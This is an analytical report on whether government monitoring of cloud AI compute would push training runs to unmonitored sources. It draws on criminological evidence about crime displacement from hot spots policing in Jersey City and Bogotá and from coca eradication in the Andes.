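# Does monitoring one source of AI computing power push training to unmonitored ones?

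## What displacement is and how it is measured

Displacement occurs when a rule causes an activity to move to a place, method or supplier that the rule does not cover. Criminologists have studied it for decades, mostly to find out whether extra policing in one street pushes crime into the next. Proposals to oversee the development of powerful AI systems by monitoring computing power, or "compute", now raise the same worry. Governments can monitor some sources of compute fairly easily, above all the cloud companies that rent out AI chips over the internet, but other sources are much harder to monitor.

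Suppose a developer rents several thousand chips from a cloud company to train a new model, and the government then orders cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report on them. The developer can stay and be reported. It can also buy chips and run them in its own building, split the work among several sites that are each too small to attract notice, or rent from a company in a country that has no such order. If most developers stay, the order gives the government a good view of AI training, but it reveals less as more of them leave.

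### Training runs, chips and thresholds

A training run is a long computation in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, using a large body of data, to improve the model's outputs. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, or FLOP/s. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s will together perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days.

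Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Its dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, *AI Chip Owners*, counts one million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100.

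Most AI developers rent their computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and judged that this had made it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), even OpenAI and Anthropic predominantly use capacity rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The exception was xAI, which owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired the company. An on-premise cluster is a set of linked chips that the developer owns and runs itself. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though they keep part of it for their own use.

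This concentration makes the cloud attractive to regulators. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking to cloud providers, and the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2024. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would verify the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and report customers who match a "high-risk" profile. The duty would start at a threshold of total FLOP, which they suggested initially setting near the level used for models such as GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP, so they would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

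Rented cloud compute would then be the covered channel, the source of supply that the rule monitors. An on-premise cluster would be an uncovered channel under the basic scheme, although Egan and Heim raised the possibility of extending the scheme to companies' in-house compute.

### The forms displacement takes

The usual classification goes back to the criminologist Thomas Reppetto, who in 1976 described five ways a thwarted offender might adapt: by changing place, time, target, method or type of offence. Later writers sometimes add a sixth, a change of offender. Most of these have counterparts in AI training, some closer than others.

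| What changes | In crime | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to the next neighbourhood | A developer rents chips in a country without the rule |
| Time | A thief waits until the patrol has gone | A developer finishes its run before the rule takes effect |
| Target | A car thief picks cars without a steering lock | A developer buys chips instead of renting from a company that reports |
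| Method | A burglar uses the front door after a gate closes the back alley | A developer splits a run among sites or accounts, each under the threshold |
| Offence | A burglar turns to cheque fraud | A developer adapts an existing model instead of training a new one (a loose match) |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A firm outside the rule's reach trains the model that another firm gave up |

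In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), a US Justice Department guide for police, Guerette prefers to call the last of these "replacement", because no individual offender has changed behaviour. Several forms can also occur together. Hesseling's *Displacement* gives the example of a burglar who changes neighbourhood, tactics and hours at once. A developer could likewise buy chips, spread them over several sites and put some of those sites abroad.

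Changing methods to avoid monitoring has a close precedent in banking. Egan and Heim recount that after US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their transactions across accounts and days, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to try the same with training runs.

When Britain began requiring steering locks on new cars at the start of the 1970s, thieves switched targets to older cars. *Step 49*, a lesson for crime analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that new cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, while the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant. The lesson presents this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement offset most of the gain, at least in the short run.

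### When an actor moves

Thieves switched readily because an unlocked older car stood in the same street and took no new skill to steal. In rational-choice theory, offenders weigh reward against risk and effort. Clarke and Weisburd write in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that displacement therefore depends on whether the alternative offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. They contrast this with Germany, where motorcycle thefts fell after the country introduced helmet laws, which exposed a thief riding off bareheaded. There was no substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars were harder to steal, bicycles were less useful for getting about, and neither offered the same thrill.

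For compute, a developer moves a training run from the cloud to an uncovered channel only if the extra cost of that channel, *c*, is less than the burden of being monitored, *m*. That burden consists of paperwork, delay, the risk that plans leak, and whatever the government may do with the information. Let *v* be what the run would have been worth to the developer, beyond its cost, before the rule. If both *m* and *c* exceed *v*, the developer gives up the run.

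In an example with invented figures, two customers of the same cloud company are planning the same training run. Moving it elsewhere would cost either of them an extra $15 million because of delay, weaker connections between chips and hardware that stands idle afterwards. The first customer, a well-known laboratory, has nothing to hide from the government and would spend only $1 million on legal work and staff time to answer the questions, so it stays. The second is a front company renting for a military contractor on the US Entity List, a register of organisations that American firms may not freely supply. If the provider identified the real customer, the run would end and the front company would lose the $40 million the run was worth to it, so it pays the $15 million to move.

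Both customers face the same rule and the same cost of leaving, but the rule is a heavier burden on the front company, which is the customer the government most wants to find. If the cloud company's customers were nineteen such laboratories and one front company, the rule would displace only 5% of the compute, but that 5% would matter most. The amount of compute displaced is therefore a poor test, taken alone, of a rule meant to catch a few dangerous actors, though it is a better test of one meant to give a general picture of who is training what.

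The value of *c* also varies between developers. It is close to zero for a company that already owns a large cluster and high for a start-up that has never built one. An actor will normally choose the uncovered channel with the lowest *c*, which makes displacement partly predictable. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* advises analysts to ask which changes would be easiest for offenders, since offenders have difficulty adapting quickly and tend to choose what resembles their old habits. A regulator should therefore expect developers to try a second account with another provider, or a provider abroad, well before they build a data centre. Egan and Heim likewise warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who place a high value on privacy might leave for countries with lighter rules.

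### The opposite result

A rule can also reduce the unwanted activity in places it does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd named this the diffusion of benefits, and defined it as the spread of a measure's beneficial influence beyond the places, people, offences or times it targets. They traced it to two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches. A bus operator in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the schoolchildren responsible did not know which buses had them. In discouragement, the reward no longer seems worth the effort, even though the risk of arrest is unchanged. After coin-fed gas and electricity meters were removed from burgled homes on one British housing estate, burglars could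 no longer count on finding a meter full of cash, and the risk of burglary fell across the estate as a whole.

Both mechanisms depend on what people believe about *m* and *c*, which can be wrong. A front company that does not know which providers report their customers may avoid all providers. Providers outside the rule might also start checking customers to protect their reputation, which would raise the burden of monitoring in a channel that no law covers.

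### Two measures

The simplest measure is the displacement ratio:

displacement ratio = rise in uncovered channels caused by the rule ÷ fall in the covered channel caused by the rule

net effect = 1 − displacement ratio

In one of Guerette's examples, a target area has 100 fewer crimes after a police project and a neighbouring area has 50 more. The ratio is 0.5, so the net reduction is half of the reduction in the target area. A ratio of 0 means that nothing moved, and a ratio of 1 means that everything that left the covered channel moved to an uncovered one. A ratio above 1 means that the rule made matters worse, and a negative ratio indicates diffusion of benefits.

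The ratio needs some care when applied to compute. A fall in crime is always welcome, but a government that only wants to monitor AI training may not want less of it, so a run that a developer abandons is not obviously a success. The ratio also leaves out the training that stays in the cloud. If cloud training falls from 1,000 units to 990 and on-premise training rises by 10, the ratio is 1, the worst score short of backfire, yet the government can still see 99% of what it saw before. The ratio therefore has to be reported with the size of the fall.

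The word "caused" in the formula hides most of the difficulty, because activity rises and falls for many reasons. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson dealt with this in 2003 by adding a comparison area. Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, explain and extend, uses three areas: the target area A, a buffer area B where displaced crime would most likely go, and a control area C that the measure does not affect. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after,

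WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The denominator is the change in the target area relative to the control, which is negative if the measure worked. The numerator is the same change for the buffer. If the measure worked, a positive quotient means that the buffer also improved (diffusion), and a negative one means that it got worse (displacement). Between 0 and −1, displacement cancelled part of the gain; near −1, it cancelled about all of it; below −1, the programme did more harm than good. Above +1, the buffer improved more than the target area. The sign can't be interpreted this way if the target area did not improve relative to the control, because there is no gain to displace.

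Guerette works through the example of a project in Lancashire, England, where crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Guerette gives the quotient as 0.411, but the six counts actually give 0.26. The conclusion still holds, because either figure means that the buffer area also benefited, though less than the target area.

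Multiplying the top and bottom of the WDQ by C₁ turns each into the difference between what happened in an area and what would have happened if that area had changed in proportion to the control. The WDQ is therefore the displacement ratio with its sign reversed, provided that the control is a good guide to what would have happened anyway.

Comparing against a control matters a great deal in an industry growing as fast as AI. Suppose large developers use 400,000 H100-equivalents of cloud compute before a rule and 420,000 after it, while their on-premise clusters grow from 100,000 to 165,000. Suppose also that the control, a comparable use of chips that the rule doesn't affect, grows by a quarter, from 200,000 to 250,000. At that pace, cloud use would have reached 500,000 and on-premise use 125,000. Cloud use is therefore 80,000 lower than it would have been without the rule, and on-premise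 use is 40,000 higher, which makes the displacement ratio 0.5 and the WDQ −0.5.

### Why the numbers are hard to get

Displacement is usually hard to see in real data because nobody is required to report on unmonitored channels. Epoch AI bases its figures on company disclosures, press reports and outside analysts' estimates, and notes that developers rarely reveal exactly which chips they have available. Its estimate of Chinese-owned compute leaves out smuggled chips, so a shift from legal purchases to smuggling would appear only as a drop in compute.

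Displaced activity is also hard to detect against a large background. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, by Weisburd and Green, describes a block in Minneapolis where a change of 49 emergency calls in a year was statistically significant. The two blocks around it had 1,116 calls, so even if all 49 had moved there, the increase would have been about 4%, which is easily mistaken for ordinary variation. They concluded that studies of this kind are biased towards finding no displacement. The background is even larger for compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster of 50,000 would be about a third of one percent of the total. Weisburd and Green also point out that displacement and diffusion can occur together and cancel out in the totals, so that the buffer appears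 unchanged.

Studies can also overestimate displacement. Ratcliffe and Breen repeat Clarke's warning that people have sometimes blamed displacement for increases that might have happened anyway. For example, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly interested in owning compute as well. If a rule requiring cloud providers to check their customers had come into force that year, both moves would have looked like attempts to avoid monitoring.

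A good control would separate the two explanations but is hard to find. Displaced developers might move to a neighbouring country without the rule, which would otherwise seem the natural control. Their arrival would raise the control's figures and make the rule's effect on the cloud look bigger than it was. An evaluation that stops after a year may also miss new data centres, which take time to build.

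Some criminologists follow individual offenders instead of relying on totals. Hesseling describes a Dutch study in which Van Gemert observed drug dealers on two Amsterdam streets and saw them change their hours, places and disguises as police pressure increased. Large AI developers are few enough to study individually, and Egan and Heim expected their threshold to capture only a handful of models at first. A researcher could ask each company why and when it decided to buy its chips, although a front company like the one in the earlier example is unlikely to answer.

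## Hot spots policing and crime in nearby streets

Hot spots policing has given criminologists some of their best tests of displacement. A hot spot is a very small place, such as a street corner, a block or a single building, with far more crime than its surroundings. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, cite studies in which half of all criminal events happened in such places. Police departments focus on hot spots and may add patrols, make more arrests, or change whatever attracts offenders, such as bad lighting or a derelict building where dealers hide drugs. When the Police Executive Research Forum surveyed 176 US departments, nearly nine in ten were using the approach against violent crime.

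Critics usually object that crime will move to nearby streets. An extra patrol doesn't reduce a dealer's need for money or a customer's addiction, and the next street may be two minutes' walk away with no officer in it. The cost of moving, *c*, therefore looks close to zero. If the critics were right, the displacement ratio would be near 1, and the policy would only move a city's crime from one place to another.

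### The Jersey City study

Most early evaluations tested this objection poorly because researchers designed them to measure the effect on the hot spot and treated the neighbouring streets as secondary. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises a field study in Jersey City, New Jersey, whose main outcome was displacement. The journal version is *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006).

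The researchers chose sites where any displacement would be easy to see. Each had a lot of crime in a small area, with no physical barrier around it. The surrounding streets had enough crime for a fall to be noticeable, but not so much that it would hide a rise. The researchers also looked for crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed offenders who needed the income would feel pressure to continue. Cornelison Avenue had street prostitution, and Storms Avenue had drug dealing and violence. The researchers dropped a third site, chosen for burglary, because the police carried out the plan inconsistently there.

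The researchers drew two buffer areas around each target area, one immediately next to it and one further out. The buffers got no extra policing. Officers had maps of the boundaries and had to justify any arrest they made in a buffer. The effort inside the target areas was intense. On Storms Avenue, a nine-officer narcotics squad worked an area that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat offenders. The police also used building codes to press landlords and shopkeepers there to remove opportunities for dealing. On Cornelison Avenue, two full-time officers arrested prostitutes, and policewomen posing as prostitutes caught clients in seven sting operations. The city also fenced off a troublesome patch of woodland, and community groups offered social services and drug treatment.

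Both trades were visible from the street, so 12 trained observers counted the activity directly. They made more than 6,000 observations before, during and after the crackdown, each covering a single block for 20 minutes.

In the first month, observed prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three events per observation to one. After an adjustment for citywide trends, it fell by 63% in the inner buffer and 55% in the outer one. Observed drug activity fell by 55% in its target area. It also fell by 33% to 80% in the buffers, depending on the buffer and the period, but there was so little of it there to begin with that these falls were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The study had no comparison site, so only the adjustment, which relied on emergency calls across the city, separates the effect of the police from a general decline.

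The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom the police had arrested at the two sites, and hired an ethnographer to talk to people around Cornelison Avenue. Only three prostitutes and six drug arrestees, roughly one in ten of each group, reported moving their business. Most lived near where they worked, and moving even to the next street was hard. Prostitutes preferred streets where they knew they could find help, and dealers feared the people who already controlled other corners. One dealer told the interviewers, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in."

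However, the interviews were unlikely to include dealers who had left early for another part of town, because the people interviewed had been arrested in the target area. The street counts could also miss crime. Some prostitutes began arranging meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting outside, and the observers, who could see only the street, would have recorded that as a fall in prostitution. Weisburd and colleagues write that such changes of method were not uncommon.

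The study offers two explanations for the improvement in the buffers. The police had taken some offenders off the street for long periods, and these people had probably been committing crimes on neighbouring blocks too. Offenders also did not know where the crackdown ended or how long it would last, so they acted on guesses.

### What the reviews found

Two sites in one city cannot settle the matter. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, collected 44 evaluations that had counted crime in at least one buffer area. Sixteen of them gave enough figures for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. For each target and buffer area the reviewers calculated

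odds ratio = (crimes before × control crimes after) ÷ (crimes after × control crimes before)

A value above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. In Guerette's Lancashire example, the ratio is 1.94 for the target area and 1.17 for the buffer.

Across the 16 studies, the pooled ratio for the buffers ranged from 1.04 to 1.14, depending on which figures the reviewers used from studies that reported several. The lower value is not statistically distinguishable from no change. The reviewers also pooled the studies by design and by type of policing, and some studies appear in more than one group.

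| Group of studies | Number | Odds ratio, target areas | Odds ratio, buffer areas (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 5 | 1.34 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) |
| Non-randomised studies | 11 | 1.08 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.05) |
| Problem-oriented or community policing | 6 | 1.20 | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Mainly extra officers | 8 | 1.19 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.10) |

Randomised trials are the most trustworthy studies, but there were only five. In them, the buffers had about 13% less crime than expected from the controls. Schemes that mainly added officers neither raised nor lowered crime in the buffers. Schemes that tried to fix the causes of trouble at a site tended towards diffusion of benefits, but the effect was not statistically significant.

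Still, 39% of the 44 evaluations reported some displacement, while 43% reported diffusion. Bowers and colleagues warn against reading much into such a tally, and about half of the evaluators had not looked for diffusion.

The larger 2019 review by Braga and colleagues covers 65 studies containing 78 tests of hot spots policing, and 27 of the studies were randomised. Researchers reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder in 62 of the 78 tests. Where they measured the effect on surrounding areas, the benefits were more likely to spread there than crime was to move there.

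Hot spots policing moderately reduces crime in the hot spots themselves. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, reanalysed 60 of those tests and estimated an average reduction of 16% relative to the control places. The older method, which gave 8.1%, relied on Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. That spread depends on whether a study counts crimes per building or per police district, so values of *d* from different studies are not comparable. The newer method, which gave the 16% estimate, uses the same cross-multiplication as the odds ratio above, but with crime rates.

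Displacement is hard to detect when the effect is this size. Weisburd and Green warned that even if every crime the police prevented at a hot spot moved to nearby streets, the rise would be small compared with the crime already there. A study with a couple of dozen hot spots could easily miss it. The reviews also draw on many of the same trials, some of which Braga or Weisburd ran, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

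### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Colombia. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger trial, run with the city of Bogotá in 2016. It randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections, to extra policing, better municipal services, both or neither. For eight months, police spent an extra 77 minutes a day on 756 segments, on top of the 92 that comparable streets received. The city assigned 201 segments to receive services such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, and 75 of these also got the extra patrols. The city hired no new officers, but police gave extra time to only two of the roughly 130 segments in each patrol area, so the others lost only about a minute a day. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of an online catalogue of policing evaluations, rates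 the study as very rigorous and its results as mixed.

Reported crime fell by 13% on street segments with extra patrols and by 18% on those with better services, but neither fall was statistically significant. These estimates amount to about 101 fewer crimes on treated segments, compared with 914 more on streets within 250 metres of them. The estimated net increase is 813 crimes, or about 2% of the city's total, with a 90% confidence interval from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more.

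Taken literally, these figures give a displacement ratio of about 9. Movement alone cannot explain an increase from 101 crimes to 914 unless the offenders who moved also began offending far more often. Most of the total comes from multiplying the estimated effect of extra patrols, 0.017 additional crimes per nearby street over eight months, by the 52,095 such streets, so a small error in that estimate changes the total by hundreds.

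The results differ by type of crime. Across the city, property crime rose by an estimated 990 crimes, while violent crime fell by 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between property and violent crime is significant at the looser 10% level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference. A thief who sees a patrol still needs money and may steal on the next street, whereas a drunken fight that an officer prevents may never happen. They cite two other studies that fit this explanation, one finding that drug trafficking in Mexico moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased, and another that drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. The burglary site that dropped out of the Jersey City study would have helped test this explanation.

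The Bogotá study is worth taking seriously mainly because of its scale. The median hot spots study has fewer than 30 treated places, and Blattman and colleagues doubt that such small studies can be as precise as their published results imply. They think the earlier evidence is still compatible with large effects in either direction. Their own design had about ten times the power of earlier studies to detect effects on nearby streets.

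Even so, the experiment doesn't overturn the reviews. The average diffusion effect in an earlier version of the Braga review falls just inside Bogotá's 90% confidence interval. The direction of the effect also depends on the method. When Blattman and colleagues counted how many treated streets lay near each street, rather than only whether any did, the estimate for patrols changed from a slight rise in nearby crime to a slight fall. They also found that a simpler analysis would have shown large and highly significant displacement. Streets close together tended to end up in the same group in any random draw, so that analysis would partly have measured differences between districts.

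In the journal version of the Bogotá study, which has the same title, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) rule out a citywide reduction in total crime of more than 2%. Their best estimate is that the crime moved nearby, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

The police also used different tactics in the two cities. In Jersey City they arrested and prosecuted many offenders, some of whom had probably been active in the buffers too. In Bogotá the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, so the experiment tested little besides police presence. The eight schemes in the 2011 review that mainly added officers likewise brought no benefit to their buffers.

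### The limits of buffer areas

All of these designs measure displacement over short distances. Many US studies checked only one or two blocks around the hot spot, and Bogotá's main estimates stop at 250 metres. If a burglar starts driving to a distant suburb, those burglaries fall outside the buffer and may inflate the crime figures for the control area. A wider buffer would include more of these moves, but ordinary variation in crime across the larger area could hide them.

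Hot spots policing probably displaces little street crime. Bowers and colleagues cite ethnographic research suggesting that offenders seldom travel far to find new opportunities. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of interventions covering larger areas, found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. But measuring crime in a buffer zone around the targeted area can detect only a change of place, so it may miss crime that continues at different hours or by different methods.

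### From street offenders to AI developers

Most of what kept Jersey City's drug dealers in place doesn't apply to AI developers. A developer plans a large training run well in advance, can pay lawyers to find out exactly what a rule covers, and can use chips in another country without moving its staff. A useful buffer for compute would therefore be a list of the sources of computing power that the monitoring doesn't cover. Watching only the other cloud companies in the same country could miss training that moved abroad.

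The findings on diffusion apply least well to AI computing power. In Jersey City, nearby streets probably improved because police made arrests and because offenders did not know the crackdown's limits. A reporting rule involves no arrests, and developers can see from a published compute threshold when they must report. A front company may still be unsure how closely a provider checks its customers, but a government should not count on a cloud rule to discourage training that the rule does not cover.

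The Bogotá study's distinction between motives is tentative, but it applies more naturally to AI and suggests more displacement. AI companies resemble the Mexican traffickers more than people in a bar fight, because they plan ahead and their motive persists. A company that has hired researchers and raised money for a model will still want to train it after a rule makes one source of compute less attractive.

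Most of the offenders interviewed in Jersey City did not move, even though they still needed the income, because other places were unfamiliar or already belonged to someone else. These obstacles do not depend on offenders being poor or impulsive, so they should apply to AI developers as well. A company that has adapted its software to one provider's chips and network would lose time by leaving, and it might find that others had already leased the capacity it wanted. How much this would hold back a well-funded developer depends on the cost of each source of computing power, which cannot be estimated from policing studies.

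Even with 1,919 randomly assigned street segments, the Bogotá experiment could not establish whether crime in nearby streets had risen or fallen. A compute rule would apply to a handful of large developers, all at the same time, with no random assignment, so industry totals are unlikely to yield a reliable displacement ratio. To avoid the weakness of the Jersey City interviews, researchers who traced individual companies instead would need to include those that had left the monitored providers, since those that remained could say little about why others had gone.

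The prostitutes who began arranging meetings in advance may be the closest parallel to developers under a cloud reporting rule. They continued to work but stopped doing the part that police could see. If developers split their training runs among several accounts, each below the reporting threshold, the number of reported runs would fall, as the observers' counts did, without any reduction in training.

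## Coca eradication and cocaine interdiction in the Andes

Coca control is a test of displacement over much longer distances than hot spots policing, whose evaluators seldom looked more than a few blocks away. Cocaine comes from the leaves of the coca bush. The bush grows in only a few countries, chiefly Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, according to *Illicit crop cultivation*, a data page from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Since the 1980s these countries, often with US money and equipment, have tried to destroy the bushes (eradication) and stop shipments of coca products (interdiction).

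Critics of these campaigns often describe a "balloon effect", in which pressure on coca growing in one country increases it in another. Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, in *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, quote a definition by the drug policy researcher Peter Reuter. By his definition, tougher enforcement in one place moves the activity to another with some temporary inconvenience, and drug users notice little change in price or supply. This amounts to a displacement ratio of about 1.

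### Coca cultivation since 1990

UN estimates of the area under coca, in hectares, show why the idea caught on.

| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 40,100 | 171,600 | 211,700 |
| 2000 | 163,300 | 58,000 | 221,300 |
| 2010 | 62,000 | 92,100 | 154,100 |
| 2024 | 261,000 | 124,100 (all countries except Colombia) | 385,100 |

The figures up to 2010 come from Raffo López and colleagues, whose total for 2010 is slightly higher than the sum of their national figures. Colombia's 2024 figure comes from Parada Lugo's *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops* (2026), and the world total for that year comes from UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*.

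In the 1990s President Alberto Fujimori of Peru cracked down on the drug trade, and Bolivia began a harsh eradication plan near the end of the decade. Between 1990 and 2000, coca cultivation fell by 113,600 hectares in the two countries combined and rose by 123,200 hectares in Colombia. If the crackdowns caused the whole fall and displacement caused the whole rise, each hectare lost in Peru and Bolivia led to about 1.08 new hectares in Colombia.

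The next decade fits the balloon effect less well. Under the US-backed Plan Colombia, Colombian police sprayed large areas of coca with herbicide from aircraft. Colombia lost 101,300 hectares of coca between 2000 and 2010, but Peru and Bolivia gained only 34,100, a ratio of 0.34 on the same generous assumptions. Some of Bolivia's increase also had domestic causes, since coca growers had revolted against eradication and Evo Morales's government chose to tolerate 20,000 hectares of the crop.

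Between 2010 and 2024, the area under coca roughly quadrupled in Colombia and grew by about a third elsewhere. Moving a fixed amount of coca from one place to another could not produce growth in both. Parada Lugo reports that Colombia's annual growth slowed from 43% in 2021 to 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 3.5% in 2024. LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026) reports that coca in Peru has declined for three years in a row. A more recent UN figure for Bolivia, in El Día's *UNODC reporta 36.400 hectáreas de coca en Bolivia* (2026), is 36,400 hectares, with growth in one of the main coca regions and a decline in the other. Colombia may soon provide another test. *Can A New President's Hard-Line Approach Stop the Spread of Coca* (McDermott and Garcia, 2026) reports that the country's incoming president promised in mid-2026 to resume eradication on a huge scale.

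All these figures are estimates, because clouds hide fields from satellites and farmers hide coca among legal crops. The US State Department put Colombia's coca at 136,200 hectares in 2000, a sixth less than the UN's estimate. Area is also an imperfect guide to output. UNODC estimates that the world's coca area almost tripled between 2014 and 2024, while cocaine production more than quadrupled.

### The air interdiction programme

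*Squeezing the balloon?* (Friesendorf, 2005) examined how far the US Air Bridge Denial Program caused the shift of the 1990s. In the 1980s Colombian traffickers bought coca paste, a crude extract of the leaf, in Peru and Bolivia and flew it in small planes to laboratories in Colombia. Under the programme, US radar stations and surveillance aircraft tracked suspicious flights, and South American air forces forced the planes to land or shot them down. The programme began in the late 1980s but was sporadic until 1995. It ended in 2001, after the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying an American missionary family, killing the mother and her baby.

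The planners expected that Peruvian and Bolivian farmers would lose their buyers, leaf prices would fall, and the farmers would give up coca. Colombian laboratories would then run short of paste, and cocaine would become scarcer and more expensive in the United States.

Within Peru, interdiction had the intended effect. Pilots charged about $30,000 to fly a load from Peru to Colombia in 1994 and about $180,000 in 1997. In the Upper Huallaga Valley, then Peru's main coca region, the price of a kilo of coca leaves fell from $3 to $0.40 between January and September 1995, and the price of a kilo of coca paste fell from $850 to $100. According to State Department figures, Peru's coca area shrank from 115,300 hectares in 1995 to 34,100 in 2000.

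Traffickers kept their laboratories supplied by finding coca leaf closer to home. They paid Colombian farmers to plant coca or threatened them into it, which spared the traffickers the flight from Peru. Colombia's coca area grew by 85,300 hectares over the same five years, from 50,900 to 136,200, while Peru's shrank by 81,200. Cocaine prices in the United States stayed fairly stable. Coca spread in Colombia even though the police there were spraying it on an unprecedented scale.

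Traffickers changed their methods too. Some sent paste by river or road, or flew it through Brazil. Peruvians and Bolivians began to make more finished cocaine themselves, and its share of the coca products seized in Bolivia rose from 9% in 1994 to 61% in 1995.

The collapse in coca leaf prices is the best evidence that interdiction contributed to the shift. From 1991 a fungus destroyed an estimated 30% of the coca in the Upper Huallaga Valley, and Peru later uprooted tens of thousands of hectares. Both made leaf scarcer, which should have raised its price. Prices fell instead, which suggests that demand was shrinking faster than supply. Friesendorf also reports that when Peru suspended its shootdowns for over a month in late 1995, smuggling flights seem to have risen sharply.

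But buyers had other reasons to leave Peru. Arrests of leading members in 1995 weakened the Cali cartel, which had probably flown most of the paste. The smaller groups that replaced it often had no planes and had to buy leaf in Colombia. Guerrillas and paramilitaries were also gaining control of Colombian territory, where they protected and taxed the crop. In Peru, a stronger economy gave farmers better alternatives to coca. Colombian planting had started to rise before the programme reached full strength, from 37,100 hectares in 1992 to 50,900 in 1995.

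Friesendorf concludes that the programme was necessary but not sufficient for the displacement that occurred. Without it, some coca would probably have moved anyway, but more slowly and in smaller amounts. He rejects the balloon picture because it implies a single cause. Coca reappeared in Colombia because the country had poor farmers, buyers with cash and large areas outside government control. A country without these conditions might not have absorbed it.

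His evidence cannot show how much of the shift the programme caused. US officials first said that one 1995 operation had brought down 27 planes, and later said 12. One official claimed the operation had cut drug flights by 47%, although nobody knew how many flights there had been.

### Statistical tests

Raffo López and colleagues tested for the balloon effect with a system of three equations, one each for Colombia, Bolivia and Peru, using UN data for 1990 to 2009. Each equation relates a country's coca area to the combined area in the other two, the street price of cocaine in the United States, the previous year's eradication and changes in policy. The method, known as seemingly unrelated regressions, allows for unmeasured shocks that affect several countries at once. When the combined coca area in the other two countries rose by 1%, the area fell by 1.06% in Colombia, 0.84% in Bolivia and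 1.33% in Peru. They concluded that eradication in any one country tended to have no net effect.

The percentages do not support such a strong conclusion, because the countries had very different amounts of coca. In 1990, 1% of the coca in Peru and Bolivia was 1,716 hectares, while 1.06% of Colombia's was 425. By 2000, the same percentages came to 580 and 1,731 hectares. The equation therefore implies that Colombia's gain would have been about a quarter of the other two countries' loss in 1990 and three times their loss in 2000, whereas the balloon picture implies that the gain and loss would be equal.

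The model also treats each country's coca as both a cause and an effect of the others', with only 19 annual observations to separate the two. Raffo López and colleagues call their estimates exploratory and advise against using them for prediction.

A much larger data set supports the opposite conclusion. Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits: Forced eradication and coca crops in Colombia*, used data on 1,116 Colombian municipalities from 2001 to 2015 to estimate how spraying in one municipality affected the change in coca area the following year, both there and in neighboring municipalities. Their spatial Durbin model estimates the two effects separately and controls for permanent differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

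Dávalos and Morales found that for each hectare sprayed from the air, the change in coca area a year later was 0.09 hectares lower in the same municipality and 0.07 hectares lower in neighbouring ones. The displacement ratio is therefore about −0.8, which indicates that spraying also curbed coca in neighbouring municipalities, a strong diffusion of benefits. Uprooting bushes by hand lowered the change by 0.06 hectares in the same municipality and had no detectable effect on its neighbours. The spillover from spraying remained when the researchers changed their definition of a neighbour.

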